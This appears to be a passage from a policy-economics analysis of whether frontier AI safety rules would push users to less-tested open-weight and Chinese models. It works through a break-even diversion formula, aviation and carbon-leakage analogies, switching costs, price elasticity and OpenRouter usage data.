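The remaining reply is that the substitution argument, stated without numbers, would defeat almost any rule that does not cover everyone at once, because some competitor is always outside the law and some customers might always prefer it. In a reaction to Newsom's veto collected by the blog thezvi, Michael Cohen said that California could have started with the bigger models and extended the law later. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) similarly told Lofgren that anyone who insists on waiting for completely clear standards will never legislate.

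Industry regulations have not always driven firms away. New York introduced cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and Bores noted that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". But his example concerns firms moving, and AI users can switch to unregulated alternatives more easily than bank customers can, because model weights can be downloaded across borders. Opponents therefore have good reason to expect AI rules to push more users elsewhere than financial rules did.

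The substitution argument does not count against every kind of rule. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the law to punish bad conduct, and a law against making a bioweapon applies whichever model the culprit used. Thezvi answered that California cannot enforce such a law against terrorists or hostile states once they have a capable model. Another remedy is to bring more developers under the rules. Axios reported in February 2026 that Bores, by then running for Congress, wanted the United States to coordinate with its allies on standards.

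The possibility of leakage is therefore not enough reason to reject a particular law. Opponents need to estimate how many users the law would move, what those people use AI for, and how much more harm they would do or suffer with the alternatives. Supporters need to estimate how much harm the law would prevent, and the less it changes what developers do, the less harm it will prevent.

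## How much switching would cancel the safety gain

A rule on leading developers can push some users to less-tested models and still make the public safer. Whether it does depends on how many users leave, how much harm the rule prevents among those who stay, and how much more harm the others do or suffer after switching. The break-even diversion is the share of users leaving at which the added harm equals the harm prevented.

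### The break-even formula

Let h0 be the expected harm per unit of use of a leading model without the rule, h1 the expected harm per unit with the rule, and ha the expected harm per unit of use of the alternatives. A unit could be a million requests, and harm could be measured in deaths or dollars, as long as both measures stay the same throughout. The rule causes a fraction d of use to move to the alternatives, and the rest stays with the leading models.

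Before the rule, average harm is h0. Afterwards, the use that stays causes h1 and the use that moves causes ha, so the average is

(1 − d) × h1 + d × ha

which is the same as h1 + d × (ha − h1). The rule reduces harm if this comes to less than h0. Subtracting h1 from both sides gives d × (ha − h1) < h0 − h1. If the alternatives are more harmful than the regulated models, ha − h1 is positive, and dividing by it gives

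d < (h0 − h1) / (ha − h1)

The numerator is the harm the rule would prevent per unit of use if everyone stayed, and the denominator is the extra harm from each unit that leaves.

In an invented example, a leading model causes 10 points of harm per unit of use, a rule cuts this to 8, and the alternative model causes 20. The safety gain is cancelled if 2/12 of use, or about 17 per cent, moves to the alternative. If 5 per cent moves, average harm is 8.6, so the rule reduces harm by 1.4 points instead of 2. If 25 per cent moves, average harm is 11, which is higher than the 10 points without the rule.

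The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, as some more invented cases show:

| Case | h0 | h1 | ha | Break-even diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 8 | 20 | 17% |
| Rule prevents much more harm | 10 | 4 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Rule prevents very little | 10 | 9.8 | 20 | 2% |
| Alternative only slightly worse | 10 | 8 | 11 | 67% |
| Alternative far worse | 10 | 8 | 100 | 2% |
| Alternative better than the leading model was without the rule | 10 | 8 | 9 | None |

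In the last case the formula gives 200 per cent, which is impossible. Even if every user left, average harm would be 9, still below the original 10. If ha were also lower than h1, each user who switched would reduce harm further. So opponents of a rule need to show that the alternatives are less safe than the leading models would have been without it, not just less safe than the regulated models.

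If the rule prevents a fraction s of the harm, and the alternative is k times as harmful as the unregulated leading model, the break-even diversion is s / (s + k − 1). In the starting example, s is 0.2 and k is 2. Because the formula depends only on ratios, people can apply it without agreeing on the absolute probability of a catastrophe, though even the ratios are hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened.

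The inputs also depend on each other. A rule like the one Bores described, which mostly requires developers to do what they already do, prevents little harm and so has a low break-even point, but it also gives users little reason to leave. A rule that makes developers refuse many more requests may prevent much more harm but also drive away many more users.

### A break-even calculation with real data

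Researchers have calculated how much switching would cancel the safety gain from a proposed aviation rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration was considering requiring safety seats for children under two, who could fly on a parent's lap. Families would have had to buy the child a ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is usually more dangerous. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. On their main assumptions, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5.4 per cent of families switched to driving.

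That threshold is low mainly because flying was already so safe that the seats could save very few children. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. Newman and colleagues assumed that each diverted flight added 300 miles of driving. With 200 miles, the threshold rose to about 13 per cent, and for flights under 135 miles driving was safer anyway. They also assumed that parents of young children have about 0.3 times the average risk of death per mile driven. At 0.2 times, the threshold was about 12 per cent, and at the average risk it was about 1 per cent.

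The main dispute was over how many families would switch. In 1995 the FAA told Congress that the seats would prevent at most 5 deaths in ten years, while families switching to less safe travel would produce a net increase of 82. The National Transportation Safety Board thought the FAA had overestimated how many families would switch, and a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that no data supported the concern. By 2003 the FAA was planning to require the seats. But in a 2011 document from the US Department of Transportation, it again argued that a requirement would cause more deaths than it prevented, partly because the cost of a trip would double for one adult travelling with an infant.

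Officials in this case had decades of crash records and knew the price increase fairly precisely, but they still couldn't agree on d. Anyone estimating it for an AI rule has much less evidence. But few duties on frontier developers would come close to doubling any price, so the families' response is probably a poor guide to how many AI users would leave.

### Who moves, and what happens afterwards

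Newman and colleagues expected the people who switched to be safer than average. With AI models, by contrast, the worry is that the users most likely to leave are those who intend harm. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating companies that rent out computing power, warns that rules in a single country would push malicious actors and high-risk projects to places with less scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

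This can change the result, as a second invented example shows. Suppose a leading model has 1,000 users, and all the harm comes from 10 who want to misuse it. Each of the 10 causes 1,000 points of harm without the rule, 800 with it and 2,000 on the alternative. The averages across all users are still 10, 8 and 20. But the rule now backfires if only two misusers leave, because total harm rises from 10,000 to 10,400. That is a diversion share of 0.2 per cent, far below the 17 per cent calculated from the averages. Meanwhile, 500 ordinary users could leave without adding any harm.

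So we learn little from counting the users or requests that have moved unless we also know what the models were used for. The formula still works if d, h0, h1 and ha all refer only to dangerous uses, but those are the hardest uses to observe. Misusers who chose an open-weight model before the rule took effect don't belong in d, because the rule didn't cause them to switch. A misuser who does switch may find the alternative too weak for the purpose, which lowers ha even if the model never refuses a request.

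Some users will also stop using AI for a task instead of switching. If a fraction q of use stops, the break-even diversion becomes (h0 − (1 − q) × h1) / (ha − h1). In the starting example, if 5 per cent of use stops, the break-even rises from 17 to 20 per cent, because that use no longer causes any harm. The formula treats this as a pure gain, which it may not be. If a hospital stops using a model that was helping it catch errors, patients are worse off, and h0, h1 and ha don't measure that loss.

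Another omission is time. Nobody can recall open weights, so attackers can keep using flaws that come to light later, and an estimate of ha based on a model's first month may be too low. But most users who switch would download weights that were already public, so a rule would worsen this problem only if it led developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed. Also, users who leave during a two-month delay may not come back when it ends.

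Finally, the formula treats ha as fixed, though a rule could change it. Foreign developers might copy the tests that American companies have to publish, or large customers might demand them. Or the extra revenue from new users might help less careful developers build stronger and more dangerous models. These effects could matter more than switching if many people already use the alternatives. In the starting example, suppose the alternative has as many users as the leading model, and the rule indirectly lowers ha from 20 to 19. This prevents half as much harm among the alternative's existing users as the rule would prevent directly if nobody switched.

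### What formal models of AI rules include

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of AI regulation, and one of them has a title that could easily mislead someone looking for support for the substitution argument. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its model for a particular use. In the simplest version, the game has four steps:

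1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level b0, at a cost that rises with the square of b0.
4. The specialist raises the safety level to b1, at a cost that rises with the square of the increase.

Revenue grows with the final safety level, b1. If either company refuses to take part, both get nothing.

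Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1. The developer's profit is then 0.5 × b1 − b0², and the specialist's is 0.5 × b1 − (b1 − b0)². Without regulation, the developer chooses 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. The developer's profit is 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.4 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit, and the developer's profit rises to 0.2. But the final product is less safe than it was before the rule, when its safety level was already above 0.4.

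Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement of this kind will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also prove that slightly higher requirements on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company would like the other to invest more but can't trust it to keep a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding.

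The harmful rule in this model applies only to the specialist, whereas a frontier duty would apply to the developer. In Laufer and colleagues' example with one developer and three specialists, a requirement on the developer alone slightly improved safety in all three uses. The model also has no unregulated rival developer and no customers choosing between products, so it can't show that users would switch. In the break-even formula, the weak rule raises h1 above h0 while d stays at zero.

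*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model of openness. A developer with a finished AI model chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator has set a threshold above which the AI model counts as open source. A developer that stays below the threshold pays a penalty, which represents the cost of duties that open models are exempt from. The EU AI Act has such exemptions. A specialist then decides how much to improve the AI model. Greater openness makes these improvements cheaper for the specialist but reduces the developer's revenue from selling access.

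The developer's response depends on how good its model is. If the model is strong, the developer earns a lot by keeping it closed and may pay the penalty, which costs the companies money without making the model more open. If the model is weak, the developer may open it to avoid the penalty, and both companies can end up better off because the specialist improves it. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws the model.

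This suggests that lighter duties on open models could change what developers publish, especially developers with weaker models, and so increase the number of alternatives. But Qiu and colleagues do not measure safety, and they leave competition among several developers to future work, so their model cannot estimate the diversion share either.

Three other models include more of what is needed, but none has users moving from a regulated supplier to an unregulated one and then adds up the harm from both. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) has two competing developers, and in one set of calculations, forcing full openness raises total welfare from about 60 to about 194 in the model's units. That total is profits plus the benefit to consumers, with nothing subtracted for accidents or misuse. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users can refuse to use AI if they don't trust it, but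 they have no unregulated product to choose instead. *Both eyes open* (2023) assumes that regulation affects every company equally, which it concedes does not hold when countries set different requirements.

### The carbon leakage analogy

Climate economists have built models of this kind because a carbon price in one country can move production to another. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, defines the leakage rate as the increase in emissions from unregulated firms divided by the decrease from regulated ones. If regulated firms cut 100 tons and unregulated firms add 30, the leakage rate is 30 per cent. At 100 per cent, the policy leaves total emissions unchanged, and above that it increases them.

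The same measure works for AI. In the starting example, if 5 per cent of use moves, harm from the regulated models falls from 10 to 7.6 and harm from the alternatives rises by 1, so the leakage rate is 1/2.4, or about 42 per cent. Setting the rate to 100 per cent and solving for d gives the break-even formula again.

Ritz breaks leakage down into how dirty the unregulated firms are compared with the regulated ones, how much production moves, and how much cleaner the regulated firms become. These correspond roughly to k, d and s. The last made a large difference in his illustrative estimates for European steel. Leakage was around 75 per cent if regulated firms cut emissions only by making less steel, but could fall to about 25 to 30 per cent if they reduced their emissions per ton by nearly 20 per cent. He also describes Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition,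 and Emissions Leakage* (2009), which modelled California's electricity industry and found that incomplete regulation could increase total emissions only if the unregulated firms were sufficiently dirtier than the regulated ones, much as ha has to exceed h0 for an AI rule to backfire.

In Ritz's model, production moves because a carbon price makes every ton of steel more expensive to make. Regulated firms produce less, the market price rises, and unregulated firms fill part of the gap. A safety filter that inspects every request would similarly add to the cost of each request, but a fixed cost such as an annual audit would not. Most duties on frontier developers would therefore probably cause less price-driven switching than the steel model suggests.

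A ban is closer to a government forcing a developer to withdraw a model. When Bitcoin mining was banned, miners could not stay and pay a little more. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that some of these bans increased total emissions, because the mining continued elsewhere and caused more emissions there than the ban had prevented at home.

Leakage can also happen within a country. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models an economy that caps emissions from firms but not from households. In the model, households keep using much more fossil energy than they would under a cap that covered everyone. An AI rule could leave a similar gap for American companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

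Predictions of leakage have not always come true. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) cites a study by Naegele and Zaklan of trade in European manufacturing, which found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. This may be partly because governments often protect exposed industries, for example by giving them permits in proportion to their output. Ritz's model also predicts much less leakage when products differ strongly. Sheet steel made outside the EU can replace sheet steel made inside it, but a company that has built its software around one AI model may need to do a lot of work to switch to another.

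## What it costs users to change models

Changing models takes much more work for some users than for others. A developer who sends requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes them on to hundreds of models, can try a different one by editing one line of code. A hospital may need to approve a new supplier, negotiate a contract and repeat its tests before any doctor sees the output. If a frontier duty makes a leading model slightly worse, the developer might switch, but the hospital probably won't.

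### What ties a user to a model

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the main switching costs. For someone who chats with a model, the largest is probably losing the personalisation built on past conversations, which is hard to transfer to a rival. Companies have more to move because tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model write and run code by itself, need permissions and have to be connected to the automated process that tests each software change. Companies also connect models to their databases and other programs through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and have to set up credentials and access rules for those connections. Some of that work should carry over to any model that supports the standard.

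Prompts and tests carry over less well. A prompt that gets a correctly formatted invoice from one model may get a chatty explanation from another, and the company finds out only by testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in the records of AI Ping, a service that routes requests to companies hosting open-weight models. In the last quarter of 2025, customers were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B although newer Qwen models were available. Li and colleagues suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a customer's own tests, though they acknowledge that a snapshot of use can't prove it. They also found that hosts of the same open-weight model differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors, so even the one-line change can break something.

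According to Taboga, banks, health providers, law firms and public bodies also need documented data handling, auditable records, control over where their data is stored, and a supplier that will compensate them if something goes wrong. Downloaded weights come with none of this, but a cloud company that hosts the weights can offer some of it. Microsoft's Azure, for example, hosts models from Meta and DeepSeek, so a bank that already has an Azure contract might be able to change models without changing supplier. It would still have to test the new model and persuade its security staff to accept it.

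Large savings can outweigh these obstacles. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But Lindy is only one company, and as a fast-growing startup with a large AI bill, it had an unusually strong reason to switch.

Individuals appear less tied to a single AI model than companies are. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025 and found that 82.4 per cent of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two. They call switching costs negligible. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Azure and found that more than half of firms rely on a single model in any given month. Most of the firms that use several still give one of them over 90 per cent of their work. The Azure records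 leave out models that Microsoft doesn't host, so some of these firms may use others elsewhere. Both findings are plausible, because opening another browser tab is much easier than replacing a model inside a working product.

High switching costs limit substitution mostly among the customers whose departure would do the public least harm. Unfortunately, someone looking for help with a cyberattack has no purchasing department or contract, and probably little chat history worth keeping.

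### The premium for closed models

The extra amount users pay for closed models is one measure of how strongly they are attached to them. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily usage and price data for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. On average, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and took about 96 per cent of the revenue. Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

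Closed models cost about six or eight times as much as open ones, depending on which of Nagle and Yue's figures is used. Their abstract says six times, which fits their finding that open models averaged 15.66 per cent of the closed price. But they also give average prices for summer 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. An article from MIT Sloan uses the corresponding discount of 87 per cent. The two ratios are probably different averages of the same data. Taboga puts "around six times" next to the two dollar figures, but their ratio is about eight.

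Nagle and Yue found that many customers used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA and on a coding test at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. In a regression that controlled for benchmark scores and, in some versions, price, open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than comparable closed ones, though the result was not statistically significant in every version. They estimate that moving customers to the better and cheaper open models would cut average prices by over 70 per cent. They put the market-wide saving at about $25 billion a year, assuming that OpenRouter, with just under 1 per cent of the market, is typical of the rest.

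Switching costs don't account for the whole premium. Changing the code is trivial on OpenRouter, so most of the premium there must come from something else. Nagle and Yue mention brand, trust and a dislike of foreign models, but say their data can't separate these causes. Customers may also be paying for qualities that benchmarks miss.

Token prices can also exaggerate the saving, since some models use more tokens to do the same job. According to Taboga's figures, Moonshot charged 40 per cent less per input token for Kimi K3 than OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 50 per cent less per output token. But K3 used more tokens, so running the same set of tests on it cost only 29 per cent less.

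OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, because they chose a service that makes it easy to try different models. Nagle and Yue therefore expect the wider market to favour closed models even more strongly. On the other hand, nobody can see how much people use open models on their own machines. *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) reports that large companies still overwhelmingly prefer closed models and that, by some measures, the closed share of their spending is rising. On OpenRouter, however, the closed share fell sharply after 2025, so the premium is not a permanent barrier.

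Still, customers who stayed with a closed model at eight times the price seem unlikely to leave over a 1 per cent price increase. A small increase could move the few who were already close to leaving, but their number can't be estimated from an average premium.

### How use changes with price

The best-known estimate of price sensitivity comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, based on records of more than 100 trillion tokens. *State of AI* plots each model's total use against its average price, both on logarithmic scales, and fits a line through the points. The line is nearly flat, and a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

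This figure compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model's price changes, or how many customers then move to a particular rival. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which can hide the customers that high prices drive away. In the same data, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and had roughly one and a half times the use. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't attempt to analyse causality, but they also call demand "relatively price-inelastic", which a trend line across different products can't establish.

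Demirer and colleagues have a better design for isolating the effect of price. Several companies often host the same model, and their prices change from day to day, so the researchers can compare hosts while holding the model's quality fixed. They estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gets a little over 10 per cent more use. They warn that they can't fully rule out other factors that affect both price and use.

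But this elasticity measures how easily customers move between hosts of the same model. A customer deciding whether to replace Claude with Qwen faces a much harder choice, and would probably respond less to a small change in price. The estimate must also come almost entirely from open-weight models, because the hosts of a closed model nearly always charge the same price. And Nagle and Yue point out that OpenRouter by default spreads requests among hosts partly according to price, so its software may account for some of the response.

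Other evidence in these studies reflects switching more directly. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took usage mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. In the most loyal groups, which had taken up Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro soon after release, about 40 per cent were still using the model five months later. That is high for this market, but most users in these groups had stopped, perhaps because a newer version from the same company had replaced the model.

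### What people say they would do

Awan and colleagues asked paying subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5 per cent said they would keep their plan, 21.7 per cent would move to a cheaper one, 20.3 per cent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 per cent would stop using AI tools. The 18 who paid for Claude gave similar answers, except that only one would stop using AI tools.

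The figure for switching comes from 14 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily lie anywhere between about 12 and 31 per cent. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit forums about technology, where people know the alternatives well.

A "competitor" also need not be a less-tested model. Among respondents who had already changed their main assistant, 21 had moved to Gemini and 14 to Claude, both closed models from leading developers. Respondents weren't asked what they would do if a frontier duty raised all these companies' prices together, so 20.3 per cent is not an estimate of the diversion share.

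If we treated the OpenRouter slope as a prediction, a 25 per cent price rise would reduce use by only 1 to 2 per cent, whereas about 35 per cent of the ChatGPT subscribers said they would switch or stop. The gap is partly because respondents can say they will leave without having to move files, learn another product or remember to cancel the subscription. Many people who intend to do these things never do. Asking about a price increase also draws attention to price, which people may ignore when they are billed automatically.

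The two figures also cover different users and different behavior. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee and often has a second assistant already open, while OpenRouter's customers pay by the token and include companies with products to maintain. The OpenRouter figure also isn't based on observed switching. Most of the gap may therefore come from measuring different things, so we can't simply average the two figures.

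### From compliance cost to lost use

Although the evidence is uncertain, we can roughly estimate how much a duty would have to cost before higher prices drove many users away. Rinehart's estimate of one full-time employee for the RAISE Act is a possible starting point, but it may well be too low. The main example here assumes a deliberately high cost of $120 million a year, which is not anyone's estimate of what an actual law would cost.

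1. **Cost to revenue.** Nagle and Yue use an Epoch AI figure that puts OpenAI's revenue in July 2025 at an annual rate of $12 billion. A cost of $120 million would be 1 per cent of that.
2. **Revenue to price.** Suppose the company passes on the whole cost and raises every price by the same proportion. Prices then rise by 1 per cent.
3. **Price to use.** The OpenRouter slope implies that use falls by about 0.06 per cent. An elasticity of one implies 1 per cent. If people did what they said in the survey, and if a small increase had a proportionate effect, about 1.4 per cent would switch or stop.

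The table repeats the calculation for other costs. The first row allows a generous $1 million for Rinehart's one employee.

| Yearly cost | Price rise | Lost use, OpenRouter slope | Lost use, elasticity of one | Lost users, survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.008% | 0.0005% | 0.008% | 0.01% |
| $120 million | 1% | 0.06% | 1% | 1.4% |
| $1.2 billion | 10% | 0.6% | 10% | 14% |

In the starting example for the break-even formula, a rule backfired if more than 17 per cent of use moved to the alternatives. With an elasticity of one, prices would have to rise by about 17 per cent to reduce use by that much, which means a compliance cost of around $2 billion a year. All the lost use would also have to go to less-tested models. But in the survey, two-fifths of those who would leave ChatGPT said they would give up AI tools altogether, and some of the others would presumably choose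 another leading developer.

A 1 per cent loss could matter for a rule that prevents very little harm, because the break-even point in one such example was 2 per cent. But a law that costs $120 million a year and prevents almost no harm would be hard to defend even if no users switched models.

It is probably too pessimistic to assume that developers would pass on the full cost of new rules to customers, especially fixed costs such as audits. A company already charging its most profitable price has no obvious reason to raise it when a fixed cost goes up, because it would lose some customers and still owe the same audit fee. Closed developers also rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 per cent for open ones. Any cost of a new duty that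 did reach customers would probably be included in the launch price of the next model.

The example is less reassuring for smaller developers. Taboga cites a report that Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026. A cost of $120 million would be 40 per cent of that revenue, and no plausible price increase would cover it. One employee would still cost only a third of 1 per cent. A law with expensive fixed requirements could therefore drive a small frontier company out of the market, forcing its customers to switch models, while barely affecting OpenAI's prices. Thresholds based on revenue would avoid much of this problem, but thresholds based only on training cost might not.

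### Why price tells us little about delay, refusals or withdrawal

None of these estimates helps much with duties that change the product itself. A customer can accept a 1 per cent price rise and carry on as before, but can't pay a little extra for an answer the model refuses to give. Refusals also affect few people, so figures for average use would hardly show them.

When Awan and colleagues asked users for their main frustration, 26 of 170 answers concerned censorship or excessive refusals, second only to the 38 about invented facts. The complaints about refusals were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Among the 26 people who rated their reasons for using Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, content policy was the most important reason. Grok is itself a closed model from a large American developer, so a frontier duty could cover it too. If the duty made Grok equally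 strict, these users would have to look elsewhere.

Someone who already uses several assistants can keep a ChatGPT subscription for ordinary work and send only the refused requests to an open-weight model. Most of the switching costs on Taboga's list don't apply to a few separate questions. OpenAI's revenue and subscriber numbers would barely change, even if the requests users took elsewhere were the ones the safeguards were meant to stop.

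Delaying a leading model's release gives the alternatives time to catch up. Nagle and Yue found that the average time the best open model took to match the best closed one on the GPQA benchmark fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. By that measure, a three-month pre-release assessment could use up a leading model's whole head start. But many customers kept using closed models even when a better open one was available, so losing the lead on a benchmark would not by itself make them switch.

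Delaying a leading model might also slow its imitators. Taboga recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract material from Claude for their own models. The claims remain contested. But if open developers do learn a good deal from models already on sale, they would also have to wait longer, and a three-month delay would reduce the leader's advantage by less than three months.

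Aubakirova and colleagues found that the most loyal users tend to arrive when a model is new and can do something earlier ones couldn't. These users then build their systems around it. If an assessment delays a release, the developer might lose these customers for years to whoever solved their problem first.

When a model disappears, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, users have to switch to another. The work of changing their prompts, tests and contracts no longer keeps them with the old model's developer. Once they have done that work for a new model, having to repeat it discourages them from going back. A short withdrawal could therefore lose the developer some customers for much longer than it lasts, especially those who had to rebuild a product. Users who switched just by opening another model in their browser can easily return.

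## How far use has moved to open-weight and Chinese models

Users were already moving to open-weight and Chinese models in large numbers before any government imposed duties as heavy as those in SB 1047, so the effect of a new rule would be whatever it added to that movement. Estimates of the movement differ widely. In 2026 the leading American companies lost most of their share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, but their share of American businesses' AI spending rose.

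### A smaller share of a much larger market

Taboga estimated OpenRouter's traffic in three separate weeks and compared use of closed models from four American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) with total use. The last column below is the difference between the two.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four laboratories | Their share | Everything else |
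|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

Over these eighteen months, use of the four laboratories' closed models grew almost fortyfold, but their share fell sharply because total use grew about 109-fold. Nearly all of the fall came after January 2026. In the year after DeepSeek released R1, use of these closed models and use of all other models both grew roughly fourteen- or fifteenfold, so the shares hardly changed. In the next six months, use of the closed models nearly tripled, while use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold.

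Besides Chinese models, "everything else" includes open-weight models from Western companies, even those the four laboratories publish themselves, and closed models from smaller developers.

Growth in the use of closed models doesn't prove that nobody switched away from them. Suppose a company uses 100 units of Claude in January, then 130 units of Claude and 70 of DeepSeek in July. If it would otherwise have bought all 200 units from Anthropic, 70 have switched, but if it could afford those 70 only because DeepSeek was cheap, none have. Traffic totals are the same in both cases.

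The timing of the fall probably has a lot to do with agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may reread files and its own earlier output at every step, so it can use far more tokens than a person asking questions, which gives its owner more reason to look for a cheap model. In November 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a report on business use of AI. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), agents overtook human users on OpenRouter in February 2026. Their traffic has since grown 37-fold, and they now account for 80 per cent of the tokens.

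Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter kept growing through the autumn. In the week of 7–13 September, Chinese models processed about 61 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens and American models about 22 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By the last full week of November, the total was 252 trillion. A Hong Kong news report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), puts Chinese models at 166 trillion that week and American models at 14 trillion. A single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion, about 40 per cent of the total.

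Those national totals aren't market shares, because they include only models that made OpenRouter's weekly ranking. The November figures leave 72 trillion tokens unassigned, so Chinese models had at least 66 per cent of the traffic, but American models could have had between 6 and 34 per cent. The totals also change when models enter or leave the ranking, even if use of those models doesn't. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that use of Chinese models rose 51 per cent in a week when use of the whole platform rose less than 4 per cent. Some of that increase presumably came from Chinese models entering the ranking.

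The ranking still helps date the change. The November week was the 31st in a row that Chinese models had led, so the streak began in the week ending 3 May 2026. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek had launched its cheap V4 model at the end of April. The Chinese lead began around the time of that launch, roughly a month or more before Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, so the order can't have started the lead, though it may have widened it.

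### Requests and money

Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter is much smaller if we count requests rather than tokens. In the week of 5–11 October, ranked Chinese models processed more than four times as many tokens as ranked American ones. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported that Chinese developers received about 48 per cent of requests that week, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. This difference suggests that people use Chinese models especially for long jobs that need many tokens, although the models missing from the ranking may explain some of it.

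American models were still ahead in spending. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reported that in August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter over the previous month were Chinese, but that Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

Lower prices can leave Chinese models with a large share of use but a small share of revenue. If they process 80 per cent of tokens at a tenth of the price, and American models process the rest, they earn 40 cents for every dollar the American models earn, or less than a third of the total. Neither share is obviously the better measure for safety, because neither shows what people used the models for.

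### The jump after R1 partly reversed

Ordinary chatbot users rarely go through OpenRouter, and the best evidence on them shows a much smaller change. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) used website traffic data from 135 countries. They found that after R1's release, Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. Visits to American services kept growing over the same period, and by August 2025 American services again had about 93 per cent of visits.

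That leaves at most about 7 per cent for the Chinese services, so they lost roughly half of their peak share within months. They still had more than double the share they started with, and monthly visits to all the services had grown from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. A sudden rush to a new model is therefore a poor guide to how many people will stay with it, but it isn't always followed by a full return to the old one.

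American businesses show a similar pattern on a tiny scale. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek reached 0.3 per cent of US companies in January 2025 and then quickly fell to 0.1 per cent, based on payment records from Ramp, a company that manages corporate cards and bills. Direct payments to DeepSeek picked up again in June 2026.

Price probably had little to do with the rush to R1's website. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most visitors used free versions. People who came out of curiosity have little reason to stay once the novelty wears off, unlike a company that is still saving money on every request. The gains also varied by country. Chinese services exceeded 20 per cent of visits in 11 countries, and did best in developing countries and those with close ties to China.

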